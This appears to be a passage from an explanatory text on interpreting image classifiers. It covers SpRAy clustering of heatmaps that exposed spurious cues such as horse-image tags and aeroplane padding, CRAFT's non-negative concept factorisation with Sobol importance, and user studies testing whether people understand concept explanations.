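The tag in the bright corner of the heatmap was easy to recognise because it was small, visible and separate from the horse, and because the researchers examined images that contained it. It is much harder to tell from a highlighted area that a model is relying on a blurred background or the shape of a fox's ear.

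People who look at heatmaps one at a time can also miss a visible cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, which groups a whole dataset's heatmaps by similarity so that people can inspect each group. Using it, they found that the Fisher vector model recognised horses in four ways: from the horse and rider, from tags in upright pictures, from tags in wide pictures, and from hurdles or other riding equipment.

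SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that manual inspection had missed. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the images square, which was usually a uniform blue because of the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The same procedure suits a ViT. Researchers can group the maps, form a hypothesis about the bright patches, then edit those patches and run the model again.

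### Heatmaps for separate concepts

Concept-based methods try to add what the model recognised to where it found it. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, collect many crops from images that a model assigns to one class and record the activations of a chosen layer. They then factorise the activation matrix $A$ into two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$A \approx UW^{\top}, \qquad U\ge 0,\quad W\ge 0 .$$

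Each column of $W$ is a direction that represents a concept, and $U$ gives the strength of each concept in each crop. People work out what a concept means from the crops where it is strongest. If these crops have no clear theme, CRAFT takes the strongest 10% and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer to look for more specific concepts. CRAFT also makes a separate heatmap for each concept.

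In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap marked a region without explaining the mistake. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpret as dirt and the ski pants people wear when clearing snow. This hypothesis is more informative because it makes a testable prediction that changing the ground or the trousers should affect the classification.

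Fel and colleagues used Colin and colleagues' prediction tasks to test whether CRAFT helped people, and reported significant improvements in two of the three scenarios. This is evidence that information about "what" can help, but not that it helps with every task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that repeats the evaluation, includes a group that saw the concepts without heatmaps, so readers can separate the value of "what" from that of "where".

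#### How concepts combine

CRAFT measures each concept's importance with its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves the concept, alone or in interaction with others. These indices recover part of what the heatmap lost in the example with ears and whiskers. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, both indices are 1/2 when the model adds the two patches' contributions. Both are 2/3 if the model needs both patches, and also if either one is enough. A sum above 1 reveals an interaction, but the indices don't show whether the two concepts complement or replace each other.

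CRAFT also can't be applied unchanged to the residual stream of a ViT, because its factorisation requires non-negative activations. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this restriction, since its features can be non-negative even when the vector it reconstructs has negative values.

#### Recognising a concept and predicting the model

More recent user studies often test whether people can recognise concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw a highlighted concept and chose the best match from five candidates. *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 responses about a CNN's concepts, shown with or without heatmaps locating them. These tasks measure whether people can understand an explanation, which is necessary for it to help them.

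*VisionLogic* (2025) uses the more demanding test, in which participants study images with explanations and predictions, then predict the model's answers for new images on their own. A control group trains without explanations. The test checks whether people have learned something about the model that carries over to other inputs.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether people could describe features trained on DINO embeddings and predict their activation. The very small study began with 21 participants and used two features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. Participants saw five images with activation scores on their patches, described what the feature responded to and then estimated its activation on other patches. A correct estimate shows that someone has understood when the feature is active. Finding out whether a bird classifier uses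 the water to choose a species would take a separate test, such as switching the water feature off.
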